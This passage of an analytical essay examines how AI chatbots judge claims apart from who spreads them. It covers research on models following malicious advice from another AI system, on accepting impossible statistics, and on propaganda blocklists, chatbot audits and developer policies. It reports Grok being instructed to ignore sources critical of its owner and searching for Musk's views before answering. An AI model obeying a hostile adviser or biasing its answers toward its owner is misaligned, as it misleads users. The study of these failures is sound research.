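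The third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos instead of these tidy scenarios. The researchers removed the brand names so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew about the products. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. When the researchers included a sentence asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the correlations rose in every case, but never above 0.31. The models also did worse with long transcripts than with short ones.

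These correlations measure whether a model is consistent with its own opinion of the speaker, so a model could trust the wrong people and still score well. A low score on the videos could also have causes other than a failure to consider incentives. Every speaker was being paid, so the incentives probably varied less than in the second experiment, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The transcripts also described the products, and a model that used those descriptions would depart, perhaps rightly, from a prediction based only on motives. Still, one sentence about incentives wouldn't have helped so much if the models had already taken them fully into account.

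The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or earlier. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on practical tasks. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best offer among listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another AI system gave them advice, which could be helpful or malicious.

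Without advice, the models succeeded between 67% and 74% of the time on average. Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points. But when Robinson and colleagues asked the same models to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, the models rated malicious recommendations negatively on average and helpful ones positively. When they weren't asked for a rating, the models followed bad advice that they could often have recognised as bad.

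There were only 24 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. The prompt also described the messages as suggestions from an outside adviser, without revealing the adviser's aims. The models were therefore failing to use their own judgement of what the adviser recommended, rather than ignoring a known liar's record. Discounting the source would have helped only if they had first worked out that the adviser was malicious.

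### Impossible statistics in good company

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap in how models handle evidence. They gave six models workplace chats in which four sources estimated the same figure, such as the percentage of a company's customers who stay. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. The key comparisons use chats in which an analyst disagreed with the other three sources.

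The researchers changed how the analyst supported the estimate. In some versions there was only a number. In others the analyst described a sound method, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. Further versions used technical jargon that didn't fit the task. The analyst's influence was

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

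If the analyst says 75% and the others average 46%, a final estimate of 46% gives an influence of 0, and a final estimate of 75% gives an influence of 1. A final estimate of 60.5% is halfway between the two and gives an influence of 0.5.

In the customer example, the analyst studied 2,400 accounts and reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which is far too narrow. The standard error for 2,400 accounts is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should be roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst would have needed about 8 million accounts to get the reported interval.

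When the researchers showed this claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, all six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, they often did not challenge it. In one trial, Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the most methodologically rigorous and adopted it. Averaged over three scenarios and all six models, the analyst gained about 74% as much extra influence from impossible statistics as from valid ones.

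That average combines three quite different results. The table shows how often the models found the flaw when they saw the claim alone, and the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on Opus 4.5. An equal share would be 25%.

| Scenario | Models found the flaw alone | Opus 4.5: method only | Opus 4.5: valid statistics | Opus 4.5: impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who stay | 95–100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
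| Return on advertising | 0–23% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 20–97% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the customer scenario, the analyst had no more influence over Opus 4.5 when giving the impossible interval than when giving no statistics. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 behaved almost the same way. Pradhan and Goley regard this as the rational response. In a variant where the model simply named the most credible source, Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics, 94% with none and 52% with the impossible interval. So the best models partly penalised the flaw where it was easy to see.

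In the advertising scenario, the analyst compared two groups of seven regions and reported a p-value of 0.00003. That value is impossible. There are 3,432 ways to pick seven regions out of 14, so the smallest p-value the test can produce is 1 / 3,432, or about 0.0003. The models rarely noticed this error even when they were looking for mistakes, so here they are unlikely to have known about it and ignored it.

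The disease scenario is the best evidence for the researchers' conclusion. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between measurements in wastewater and in clinics, which is too high for such noisy data. Opus 4.5 identified the problem 96% of the time when it saw the claim alone. In the chat, its reasoning included doubts about the figure in under 2% of trials, and the analyst gained influence. Even this comparison is a little unfair, because the solo prompt asked the models to look for statistical problems, and they also found something to criticise in every valid claim.

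Pradhan and Goley also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo. When a model was given a claim alone, the probes could usually separate valid statistics from impossible ones, even in a scenario they hadn't been trained on. When the claim was part of the chat, the probes did little better than chance. This suggests that the models weren't checking the numbers in the chat at all, rather than checking them and overruling the result, though the probes could have missed a more complex signal.

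Mentioning an analyst's possible conflict of interest changed the analyst's influence by only 0.018 on average, compared with 0.445 for adding a sound method and valid statistics to a bare number. But the hints were easy to miss. In one, the analyst says only that the calculation used the "same model I built when I sourced them", where "them" is the company under discussion. The models tested by Wu and colleagues responded well to a reward spelled out in the prompt, so models may need the motive stated plainly.

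### Do prompts to check the numbers help?

Pradhan and Goley tested whether telling the model to check its sources would help, using three prompts in chats where the analyst stood alone. The first asked the model to evaluate all sources critically, and it barely helped. The second asked it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third gave it a checklist of the kinds of flaw the researchers had planted, but in practice nobody could write such a checklist without already knowing the flaws.

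They conclude that no prompt made the models selective, because the prompts that lowered trust in impossible figures also lowered it in valid ones. Their own numbers are more encouraging. These are the checklist results, where the gap is the analyst's influence when the statistics are valid minus the influence when they are impossible.

| Model | Change with impossible statistics | Change with valid statistics | Gap before | Gap after |
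|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | −0.39 | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.45 | −0.30 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −0.01 | +0.12 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.12 | +0.24 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The gap between trust in valid figures and trust in impossible ones, a measure of discernment, widened for all six models, so by that standard the checklist helped every one of them. GPT-5.4's trust fell by 0.22 for impossible figures and only 0.04 for valid ones, which is fairly selective. The wider gap was less useful for Qwen and OLMo because they also gave impossible figures more weight than before.

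The second prompt is more realistic, and its results were mixed. With Opus 4.5, the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.24 and that of valid ones by 0.05, so the gap grew from 0.01 to 0.20. GPT-5.4's gap grew from 0.10 to 0.14. The other four models barely changed, and Sonnet 4.5 got slightly worse. The published table has no margins of error, so the small differences may be chance. It also doesn't separate the three scenarios, so the improvement may have come mostly from the customer example, where the flaw was easiest to see.

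The researchers are right that the extra suspicion has a drawback. With the checklist, the influence of valid statistics on Opus 4.5 fell from 0.68 to 0.50. If the analyst had been the only one to measure the solvent correctly, the newcomer would have received a worse answer. Whether the checklist is worth using depends on how often the figures are fabricated, and on how much harm comes from trusting a fabricated figure or discounting a valid one.

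### The combination that nobody tested

The experiments record different things, and several used models that were already old by late 2026.

| Study | What it records | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Germani and Spitale | Stated agreement, mostly with opinions | o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, January 2025 |
| Khan and colleagues | Choice of an article, paper or seller | GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, April 2025 |
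| *Whose Facts Win?* | Probability of choosing an answer, the closest to belief | Gemma 3, 2025 |
| Wu and colleagues | Consistency of product ratings with trust in the speaker | Gemma 3 4B, March 2025 |
| Pradhan and Goley | Influence of one source on a numerical estimate | Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025, and GPT-5.4, 2026 |
| Robinson and colleagues | Success at a task | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 2026 |

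The older effects may not be the same size in current systems. Models' failure to use knowledge they demonstrably have is more worrying, because it appeared in both studies of newer models.

None of the six studies varies both whether a claim is true and whether a disreputable source repeats it. The nationality, newspaper and table experiments changed the source, but neither version of the text was truer than the other. Pradhan and Goley varied the quality of the evidence, but their analyst made the original claim and had no record of deception. Robinson and colleagues varied the quality of the advice and kept the adviser's intentions hidden. Khan and colleagues included Chinese state outlets such as Xinhua and the Global Times in one of their lists, but as publishers of an article rather than as sources repeating somebody else's measurements.

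These experiments therefore can't show what a model would do in the reservoir case. Suppose it has read the laboratory report and put the chance of contamination at 90%, and then learns that the hostile broadcaster has repeated the story. Its estimate should stay at 90%. The model might instead lower it because of the broadcaster's name, or raise it because there are so many copies of the story. Finding out would require testing true and false claims, each with and without the broadcaster's coverage.

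## Lists of untrusted outlets as a filter on AI answers

A developer who doesn't trust a model to weigh the hostile broadcaster's coverage properly can remove that coverage before the model reads it. The usual tool is a list of untrusted outlets. This kind of filter is fast, predictable and cheap to run, but it doesn't check whether a claim is true, so it can remove nearly all of an outlet's pages without making the answers more accurate.

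### How people make and apply a list

Governments write some of these lists. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (The Insider, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*, 2026). By July 2024 the sanctions named 18 outlets or groups of outlets, according to Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation. In May 2024 the European Commission clarified that the sanctions also bar search engines and content-sharing platforms from offering these outlets' content to people in the EU.

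Companies have to obey the sanctions whether or not an article is accurate. The Russian government officially publishes new laws in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, a sanctioned newspaper, so blocking it also removes an authoritative copy of those laws.

Other lists come from organisations that rate publishers. Global Disinformation Index's *Report September 2025* (2025) describes one that rates news sites worldwide for disinformation risk. In 2022 the organisation rated a third of the Italian news sites it evaluated as high-risk, according to the encyclopedia article *Global Disinformation Index*. A developer who blocked every high-risk site would lose much of the Italian press, along with many accurate stories.

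A white list instead names the outlets that people can trust. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how Ukrainian civil society groups publish such lists, while government bodies keep lists of media with clear ties to the Kremlin. An AI system that read only white-listed sites would miss the reservoir residents' blog until somebody had reviewed it.

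Software usually applies a list by comparing web addresses. A filter that blocks the broadcaster's domain removes everything published there, including football results and the accurate report of the laboratory's figures, but misses propaganda copied to a new domain. DFRLab describes how sanctioned content still reaches foreign readers through the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, counted more than 49,000 posts on X in one month that linked to sanctioned domains.

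### Data voids and pages written for chatbots

The best argument for a list is that reading a page often won't reveal who is behind it. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights organisation. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group, founded it in 2021, and that both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. A fact-checker would soon learn this by reading about the organisation on other sites. A list stores the result, so a model doesn't have to repeat the search for every question.

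Lists of untrusted outlets are most attractive for data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that searches return mostly sources with a stake in the subject. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, gives the example of a superyacht called "My Legacy". Propagandists falsely claimed that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought it with stolen Western aid. Few reputable outlets had any reason to write about the yacht, so a chatbot that searched for its name could easily find mostly the false story.

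Some propagandists may create or fill data voids on purpose. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with pages for chatbots to absorb, and Maristany de las Casas (2025) warns in *Talking points* that hostile states may be attempting it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study of how chatbots respond to Kremlin-linked claims, found little evidence of grooming and attributed chatbots' references to such claims to gaps in reliable information rather than manipulation.

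How much a list can achieve depends on which explanation is right. Blocking a few hundred sites removes much of the problem if those sites are flooding the web. But if no reliable source has covered the topic, blocking the bad sites leaves the model with no sources at all. Its answer should then be "I don't know", and publishing reliable reports would help more than a longer list. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research which found that models' answers on such questions can improve greatly once fact-checking articles enter the training data.

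In the first weeks, the topic of the solvent in the town's reservoir is also a data void. A list might work well here. It would remove the broadcaster's clip and the copies on known fake sites, whose repetition could otherwise make a model too confident, and keep the residents' laboratory report. But the list could do harm if the only accessible copy of the report is on a listed site, or if the developer treats the broadcaster's presence on the list as evidence that the water is clean.

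Removing the broadcaster's pages also removes information about the campaign. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than from audited petition data. The answer is useful because it identifies the missing evidence. Filtering out every page from Chinese state media would have made the numbers harder to trace.

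### What a blocklist caught in 2,183 search results

*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a list identifies pages that support Russian propaganda narratives. A propaganda narrative is a recurring story that a campaign promotes, and its claims may be true, false or matters of judgement.

They chose 20 narratives and wrote two search queries for each, one in the campaign's terms ("Western sanctions are ruining Europe's economy") and one in neutral terms ("effects of Western sanctions on Europe's economy"). Native speakers translated the queries into nine languages. In January 2024, automated browsers in six countries submitted them to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo.

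Trained coders then read a sample of the results. Each narrative had a yes-or-no question, such as "Do sanctions against Russia primarily harm the economy and population of the EU?" If a page clearly answered yes, the coders marked it as supporting the narrative. They had instructions to judge each page by its content, not its source. Two people coded each page, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 2,183 pages in the final set, 388 (18%) supported a narrative.

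Tonneau and colleagues compared these labels with a blocklist that merged four public lists of propaganda sites. The blocklist missed 251 of the 388 supporting pages and flagged the other 137 (35%). Only 43% of the pages it flagged supported a narrative, which implies that it flagged about 319 pages (137 / 0.43) and roughly 180 of them did not support the narrative in question.

The list is still informative. It flagged 35% of the supporting pages but only about 10% of the other 1,795, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Learning that a site is listed therefore raises the probability that its page supports a narrative from 18% to 43%, which would help someone decide which pages to check first. But a developer who deleted every listed page would lose more pages that didn't support a narrative than pages that did.

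Results varied greatly between languages. In Russian, the list flagged 42% of all pages and 69% of those that supported a narrative. In German, it flagged 2 of about 54 supporting pages. In Hindi, it flagged about 33 pages, only one of which supported a narrative.

A longer list would help only partly. Of the 251 pages that the blocklist missed, 78 were on fringe or unlisted sites. With all of those sites added, the list would have caught 215 of the 388 pages, or 55%. The other 173 were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One of these, a commentary in the German daily taz, argued that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and were backfiring on Europe. A developer using an outlet list could catch it only by blocking the whole newspaper.

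These figures cover free public lists, one from research published in 2017, and search results from early 2024. A commercial list updated weekly might catch more of the newer propaganda sites, but it would have the same difficulty with taz.

### A page can support a narrative and still be accurate

Even a filter that caught all 388 pages and nothing else would remove some true statements. Some of the 20 narratives are plainly false, such as the claim that Ukraine is part of Russia and not a state. Others are political judgements that honest people disagree about. The coders' questions included whether the US strives for global dominance, whether European foreign policy has moral double standards and whether NATO's expansion provoked Russia's attack. Many Western academics and commentators would answer yes to at least one of these without any Russian influence.

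Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that propaganda can be true, impossible to test or a matter of values, and they designed their labels to record whether a page supports a narrative, not whether it is false. One page that the coders marked as supporting a narrative argued that the EU had blocked RT to silence a critical source of information. The EU did block RT, and a reader can accept that fact without concluding that the motive was to silence criticism. A filter that deleted the page would remove the fact along with the claim about motive.

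The coders often found it hard to judge whether a page supported a narrative. Their agreement was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed on 25% of the pages about whether the Russian economy can prosper under sanctions, but on only 4% of those about whether gay soldiers make the Ukrainian army weak. When two coders disagreed, the third chose "does not support" 62% of the time, so the more common mistake was to see support in a page that only discussed the narrative.

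Language models made the same mistake when Tonneau and colleagues gave them each page's text and the narrative's question. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Supporting pages caught, of 388 | Other pages flagged, of 1,795 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 137 | 180 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 310 | 280 |
| GPT-5 nano | 290 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 270 | 100 |

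GPT-5.4 caught almost twice as many supporting pages as the blocklist and wrongly flagged far fewer others, so reading a page is better than checking its address. The smaller models tended to treat any page on the topic as support, most often for questions such as whether Russia protects children from "gay propaganda", which a journalist can report on without endorsing Russia's law. A developer who used such a model as a filter could remove the neutral reporting that a chatbot needs to answer well. Tonneau and colleagues suggest asking the model to quote the passage that endorses the narrative, which would also make its mistakes easier to spot.

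### What happened when Claude couldn't see 191 sites

SWARM tested whether a list finds certain pages, but not what removing those pages does to a chatbot's answers. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested the effect on answers directly, though on a small scale.

The researchers chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover, and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. They analysed 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

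Those percentages include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the Global Disinformation Index, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it had found no independent confirmation, which is about as good as an answer can be when the only reports come from one side. Mistral answered yes, without any warning. When asked the same question eight times, it gave answers that ranged from finding no evidence of Russian control to stating it as fact.

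It is more worrying when a model presents the claim as true. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated a claim (about 25 of all 128 answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 44 of 128). Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%.

Claude did better than Mistral even though it read more of the high-risk Russian sites. It sometimes read RT, Sputnik and the state news agency TASS, while the researchers never saw Mistral read any of them. A model can therefore avoid the best-known propaganda outlets and still pass on their claims as facts. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reading state media improves answers.

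The researchers then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers. The excluded sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for one of the 34 with it.

The answers themselves didn't clearly change. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. The difference is about 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 22 points if the answers are independent. A test this small can't show whether the list made Claude's answers noticeably better, noticeably worse or no different.

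If the effect really is small, SWARM suggests this is because the same claims also appear on sites that no list would include. NPR's test gave some reason to expect a larger effect, because sites aligned with foreign governments appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story. But topics with little reliable coverage would produce both more of these sites and more mistakes, even if the sites didn't cause the mistakes. Removing the sites and asking again is a better way to find out whether they do, though the Index's test would have been much more informative with several hundred answers.

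The Global Disinformation Index is a not-for-profit company, but it has an interest in the result because part of its funding has come from technology firms that license its exclusion list, according to the encyclopedia article *Global Disinformation Index*. That is a good reason to check how it chose the questions and scored the answers. However, the result it published gives firms little reason to license such lists, and it described them as only a partial solution.

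NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, makes a much bolder claim. In *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection*, an executive reports that adding two sets of the company's data as guardrails "completely eliminated" false claims from the answers to a set of questions. The top ten chatbots had repeated Russian disinformation in one out of five answers to the same questions. NewsGuard has a financial interest in this result because it sells its data to AI companies, and its website advertises these products alongside reports such as *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*. The bigger weakness is that every question in the test was about a false claim, so a guardrail that made a chatbot reject everything would also have scored perfectly.

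### What the chatbot audits of 2026 could detect

Most audits of how chatbots handle propaganda can't detect whether chatbots wrongly dismiss true claims, because they don't ask about any true claims that disreputable sources also promote.

NPR ran one of the more careful tests, using 15 false narratives from NewsGuard that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access, for a total of 180 answers. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search engine results did.

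One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot rejected the premise, and Gemini correctly traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. A chatbot could have rejected the premise by checking who shelled the monastery or merely by noticing who was spreading the story. Both methods get the same score, although the second would fail the newcomer who asks about the reservoir.

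A chatbot that answered all 30 questions with "No, that is foreign propaganda" would score 100% and beat every chatbot NPR tested. If the researchers added 30 questions about true stories that the same governments had promoted, it would get them all wrong, and its discernment would be zero.

NPR's results also include a mistake that a list of untrusted outlets would be unlikely to prevent. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to Le Point, a reputable French magazine. Le Point had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. A list might have removed the sites that spread the video, but it can't stop a model from accepting a false story because it carries a reputable outlet's name.

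The British think tank Demos used more extreme material. Nilsson-Julien reports that its researchers took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, including a claim that Ukraine was putting soldiers' corpses into meat products, and tested five models on them in English, German and French. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers, endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6%, and in 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

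That last group is hard to interpret because leaving out the sanctions isn't the same as accepting the claim. The claims were also extreme. Carl Miller, who co-founded a research unit at Demos, called them "lurid". A model should reject such claims because they are wildly implausible and have no evidence, so rejecting them is little evidence of how it would treat a plausible, well-documented claim from the same organisation. Some of the models were also old. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4.1 Mini, the OpenAI model Demos tested, had since been retired and had never been the public ChatGPT.

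The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested access rather than accuracy by asking six chatbots in June and August for news from sanctioned Russian outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, Mistral's Vibe and Google's Gemini did so after repeated requests, and Meta AI refused, according to The Insider. Euronews reports in *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) that the first three sometimes supplied the news after reading on web pages that the outlets were under sanctions.

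This is useful evidence about compliance, and Meta AI's refusal shows that a chatbot can follow the sanctions. But a refusal counts as a success even if the RT article is accurate, and a full summary that helps a journalist debunk the article still counts as a failure. The result therefore doesn't measure how many false claims the chatbots treat as true.

An Estonian benchmark tested models without web search. It used 75 questions across three languages, according to gentic.news. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes some questions as neutral, some as containing a false assumption and others as attempts to coax the model into producing misinformation. An AI judge, calibrated to match experts from the Estonian anti-propaganda group Propastop, scored how well each model pushed back. Claude models took six of the top ten places, and Opus 4.7 came first. Because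 the models had no search results to filter, the benchmark can't show whether an outlet list would help. It also gives no credit for confirming a true claim that Russia promotes.

| Test | Subject of the questions | What counted as a good answer | Could it detect wrongful dismissal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Disinformation Index | Contested or false claims in data voids | Not repeating the claim, or challenging it | No |
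| NPR, with NewsGuard | 15 false narratives | Debunking the narrative | No |
| Demos | 50 lurid narratives from a sanctioned organisation | Rejecting or debunking the claim | No |
| Reporters Without Borders | Articles from sanctioned outlets | Refusing to supply them | No |
| Estonian benchmark | Russian propaganda narratives | Pushing back | No |

All five tests are useful for finding chatbots that repeat propaganda. But tuning a system or choosing an outlet list by these scores alone would be a mistake, because a chatbot's score improves when it rejects a false story but doesn't drop when it rejects a true one.

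An audit can include true facts without much difficulty. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) asks chatbots the same question in several languages and checks the answers against facts its researchers have established. In September 2026 it asked why Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election. The annulment did happen, and it is useful to anyone who wants to portray European elections as rigged. In two of three test rounds, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian. The audit didn't vary who was spreading the story, so the denial may have had nothing to do with sources. But a test made up only of false claims could not have recorded it as an error.

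## Writing and testing answers that judge evidence separately from its spreaders

An audit that includes true claims needs a standard for good answers. Several developers publish rules they want their models to follow, which supply part of this standard. The rules cover honesty and reliable sources, but they do not address cases where a dishonest broadcaster repeats an honest laboratory's findings.

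### What developers' published policies ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised it around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model can take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

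In August, OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters for a question such as "Why did the government poison our reservoir?", which combines a well-supported claim, that the reservoir is contaminated, with an unsupported one, that the government poisoned it. A model that rejects the whole premise will deny the contamination too.

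In an earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". On topics with several perspectives, it told them to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict. In May 1943 there was good evidence that the Soviets had carried out the Katyn massacre, but hardly any Allied official would say so publicly. In the first week of the reservoir story, the residents have a laboratory report, but almost nobody has accepted it yet.

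The same version includes an example in which a user asks for a proof of the Pythagorean theorem to be scored, first under the name Mike and then under the name Maria. The proofs are identical, so the scores should be too. The rule suits a proof because its steps are enough to judge it, whatever the name. It wouldn't suit two witnesses who each reported seeing a tanker at the reservoir, because one might be more reliable than the other.

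Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many examples added in October 2026 have overdetermined answers, so they don't help a model learn to handle difficult cases. The proof example has the same weakness. Mowshowitz otherwise found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 wording is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach.

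Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, meaning as confident as the evidence warrants, and to state clear empirical findings plainly even when some people won't like them. It also advises Claude to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. The residents' blog might look unreliable even though the laboratory report attached to it is genuine. Claude could follow all of this advice by doubting the blog's commentary and judging the report on its merits, but it would have to work out that approach itself.

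In system prompts published for its Grok models in 2025, xAI directed suspicion at established outlets. In one version, it told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In a later one, it told Grok to find sources representing all sides of a controversy and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. This assumption of bias is limited to viewpoints, so it shouldn't affect how Grok treats a newspaper's report of what a laboratory measured, though a model might not apply the distinction consistently.

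In February 2025, xAI's Grok briefly had an instruction to ignore sources that described Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's founder, as spreading misinformation. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an evidence review written by ChatGPT, reports that an engineering lead at xAI confirmed this and said the company had reversed the change. The instruction removed pages because of their conclusion, however good their evidence, whereas an outlet list removes an outlet's favourable and unfavourable pages alike. Any search on the subject would then have returned mostly uncritical pages whether or not the criticism was justified, so their agreement would not have been evidence against the criticism.

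Written instructions are also only part of an answer policy. Hetzscholdt notes that in July 2025 the technology site Ars Technica documented cases in which Grok 4 searched for Musk's views before answering, and that the behaviour varied from run to run. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A published policy describes how a developer wants a model to behave, so testing is needed to find out whether it does.

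### A procedure for contested stories

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. For a contested story, that judgement can be broken into six steps.

1. Split the story into claims that could be true or false independently of each other.
2. Trace each claim to its originator, and count copies as one source. If 300 posts lead back to one laboratory report, there is one report.
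3. Judge the evidence for each claim with the spreaders' names hidden.
4. Bring the sources back wherever a claim rests on somebody's word, or somebody may have selected the evidence.
5. State how confident the answer is, and why.
6. Report who is amplifying the story in a separate sentence.

Applied to the reservoir, the first four steps might produce this:

| Claim | Originator | Evidence | Does anyone's record matter? | Verdict |
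|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tap water contains solvent | Residents and their laboratory | Laboratory report | Only for checking that the report and samples are genuine | Very likely |
| A tanker emptied its load at night | One resident | Her word | Yes, hers | Possible |
| Ministers knew for a year | An anonymous official | The official's word, passed on by the broadcaster | Yes, both | Unconfirmed |
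| The government did it on purpose | The broadcaster | Its word | Yes | Unsupported |
| Fake accounts are spreading the story | Researchers who studied the accounts | Posting times and copied text | Less, if the data are public | Likely |

The last row is easy to forget. "This is a foreign influence campaign" is also a claim, and whoever first made it may have something to gain. If the haulage firm that dumped the solvent is the only source for it, the answer should treat it as cautiously as it treats the broadcaster's accusation against the government. Even when the accounts are clearly fake, someone else could have made them look like the broadcaster's.

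In step 3, software has to hide the source's identity before the model judges anything, because telling a model to ignore the outlet's name made little difference in the news experiment by Khan and colleagues. One way is to use two separate model calls. In the first, the model reads the pages and lists each claim with its evidence, replacing the broadcaster's name with "Source A" and removing web addresses, logos and nationalities. In the second, the model judges that list without access to the original pages.

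The first call must keep everything that bears on the evidence, including dates, methods, sample sizes and which source copied which. It should also keep the laboratory's accreditation, because the laboratory isn't just spreading the claim. Dates need particular care because Source A's record has to be considered again in step 4 if Source A made the claim before anyone had taken a sample.

Selective publication is harder to spot than missing evidence because each document looks complete. For every set of results, the model should check how many tests were run and who chose which ones to publish. If nobody will provide the total, the answer should mention that.

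### A poor answer and a good one

The newcomer to the town asks, "Is the water contaminated?" A system that judges the story by its spreaders might reply:

> Claims that the town's water is contaminated are part of a foreign disinformation campaign. A hostile state broadcaster and hundreds of fake accounts have promoted the story, and no credible evidence supports it. Accurate information is available from official sources.

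A better reply would be:

> Very likely, yes. Residents sent samples of their tap water to an independent laboratory, which found an industrial solvent. I couldn't find a second laboratory that has repeated the tests, so this could still be a false alarm. Until the water company or the health authority publishes its own results, I'd use bottled water for drinking and cooking. Boiling doesn't reliably remove solvents. I found no evidence that anyone contaminated the water on purpose. A foreign state broadcaster, which did not carry out the tests, is making that accusation and spreading it through fake accounts, along with the laboratory's findings.

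The poor answer opens with the campaign, although the newcomer asked about the water. In a passage of the October 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information and overlooked consequences. Somebody who asks whether water is contaminated is probably about to drink it, so the good answer gives a verdict and then practical advice. Bottled water costs little, and drinking the water could do real harm if the laboratory was right about the solvent.

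The statement that there is "no credible evidence" is false. A system could reach this conclusion by reading only the broadcaster's pages, or by reading the laboratory report and treating it as part of the campaign because the broadcaster had shared it. The good answer names the evidence and who produced it, so the newcomer can look for the report.

The good answer also explains its uncertainty. Given the laboratory's accuracy figures used earlier and a 30% prior, a positive result makes contamination about 90% likely. But the prior was a guess, so "90%" would look more exact than it is. It therefore says "very likely" and adds that nobody has repeated the tests, so the newcomer knows what is missing and what kind of news should change her mind.

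Sending people to "official sources" helps only if those sources have published something. They may not have in the first weeks, and the water company has its own interest in the outcome. In the good answer, the AI asks for their results but doesn't treat a lack of published results as a sign that the water is clean.

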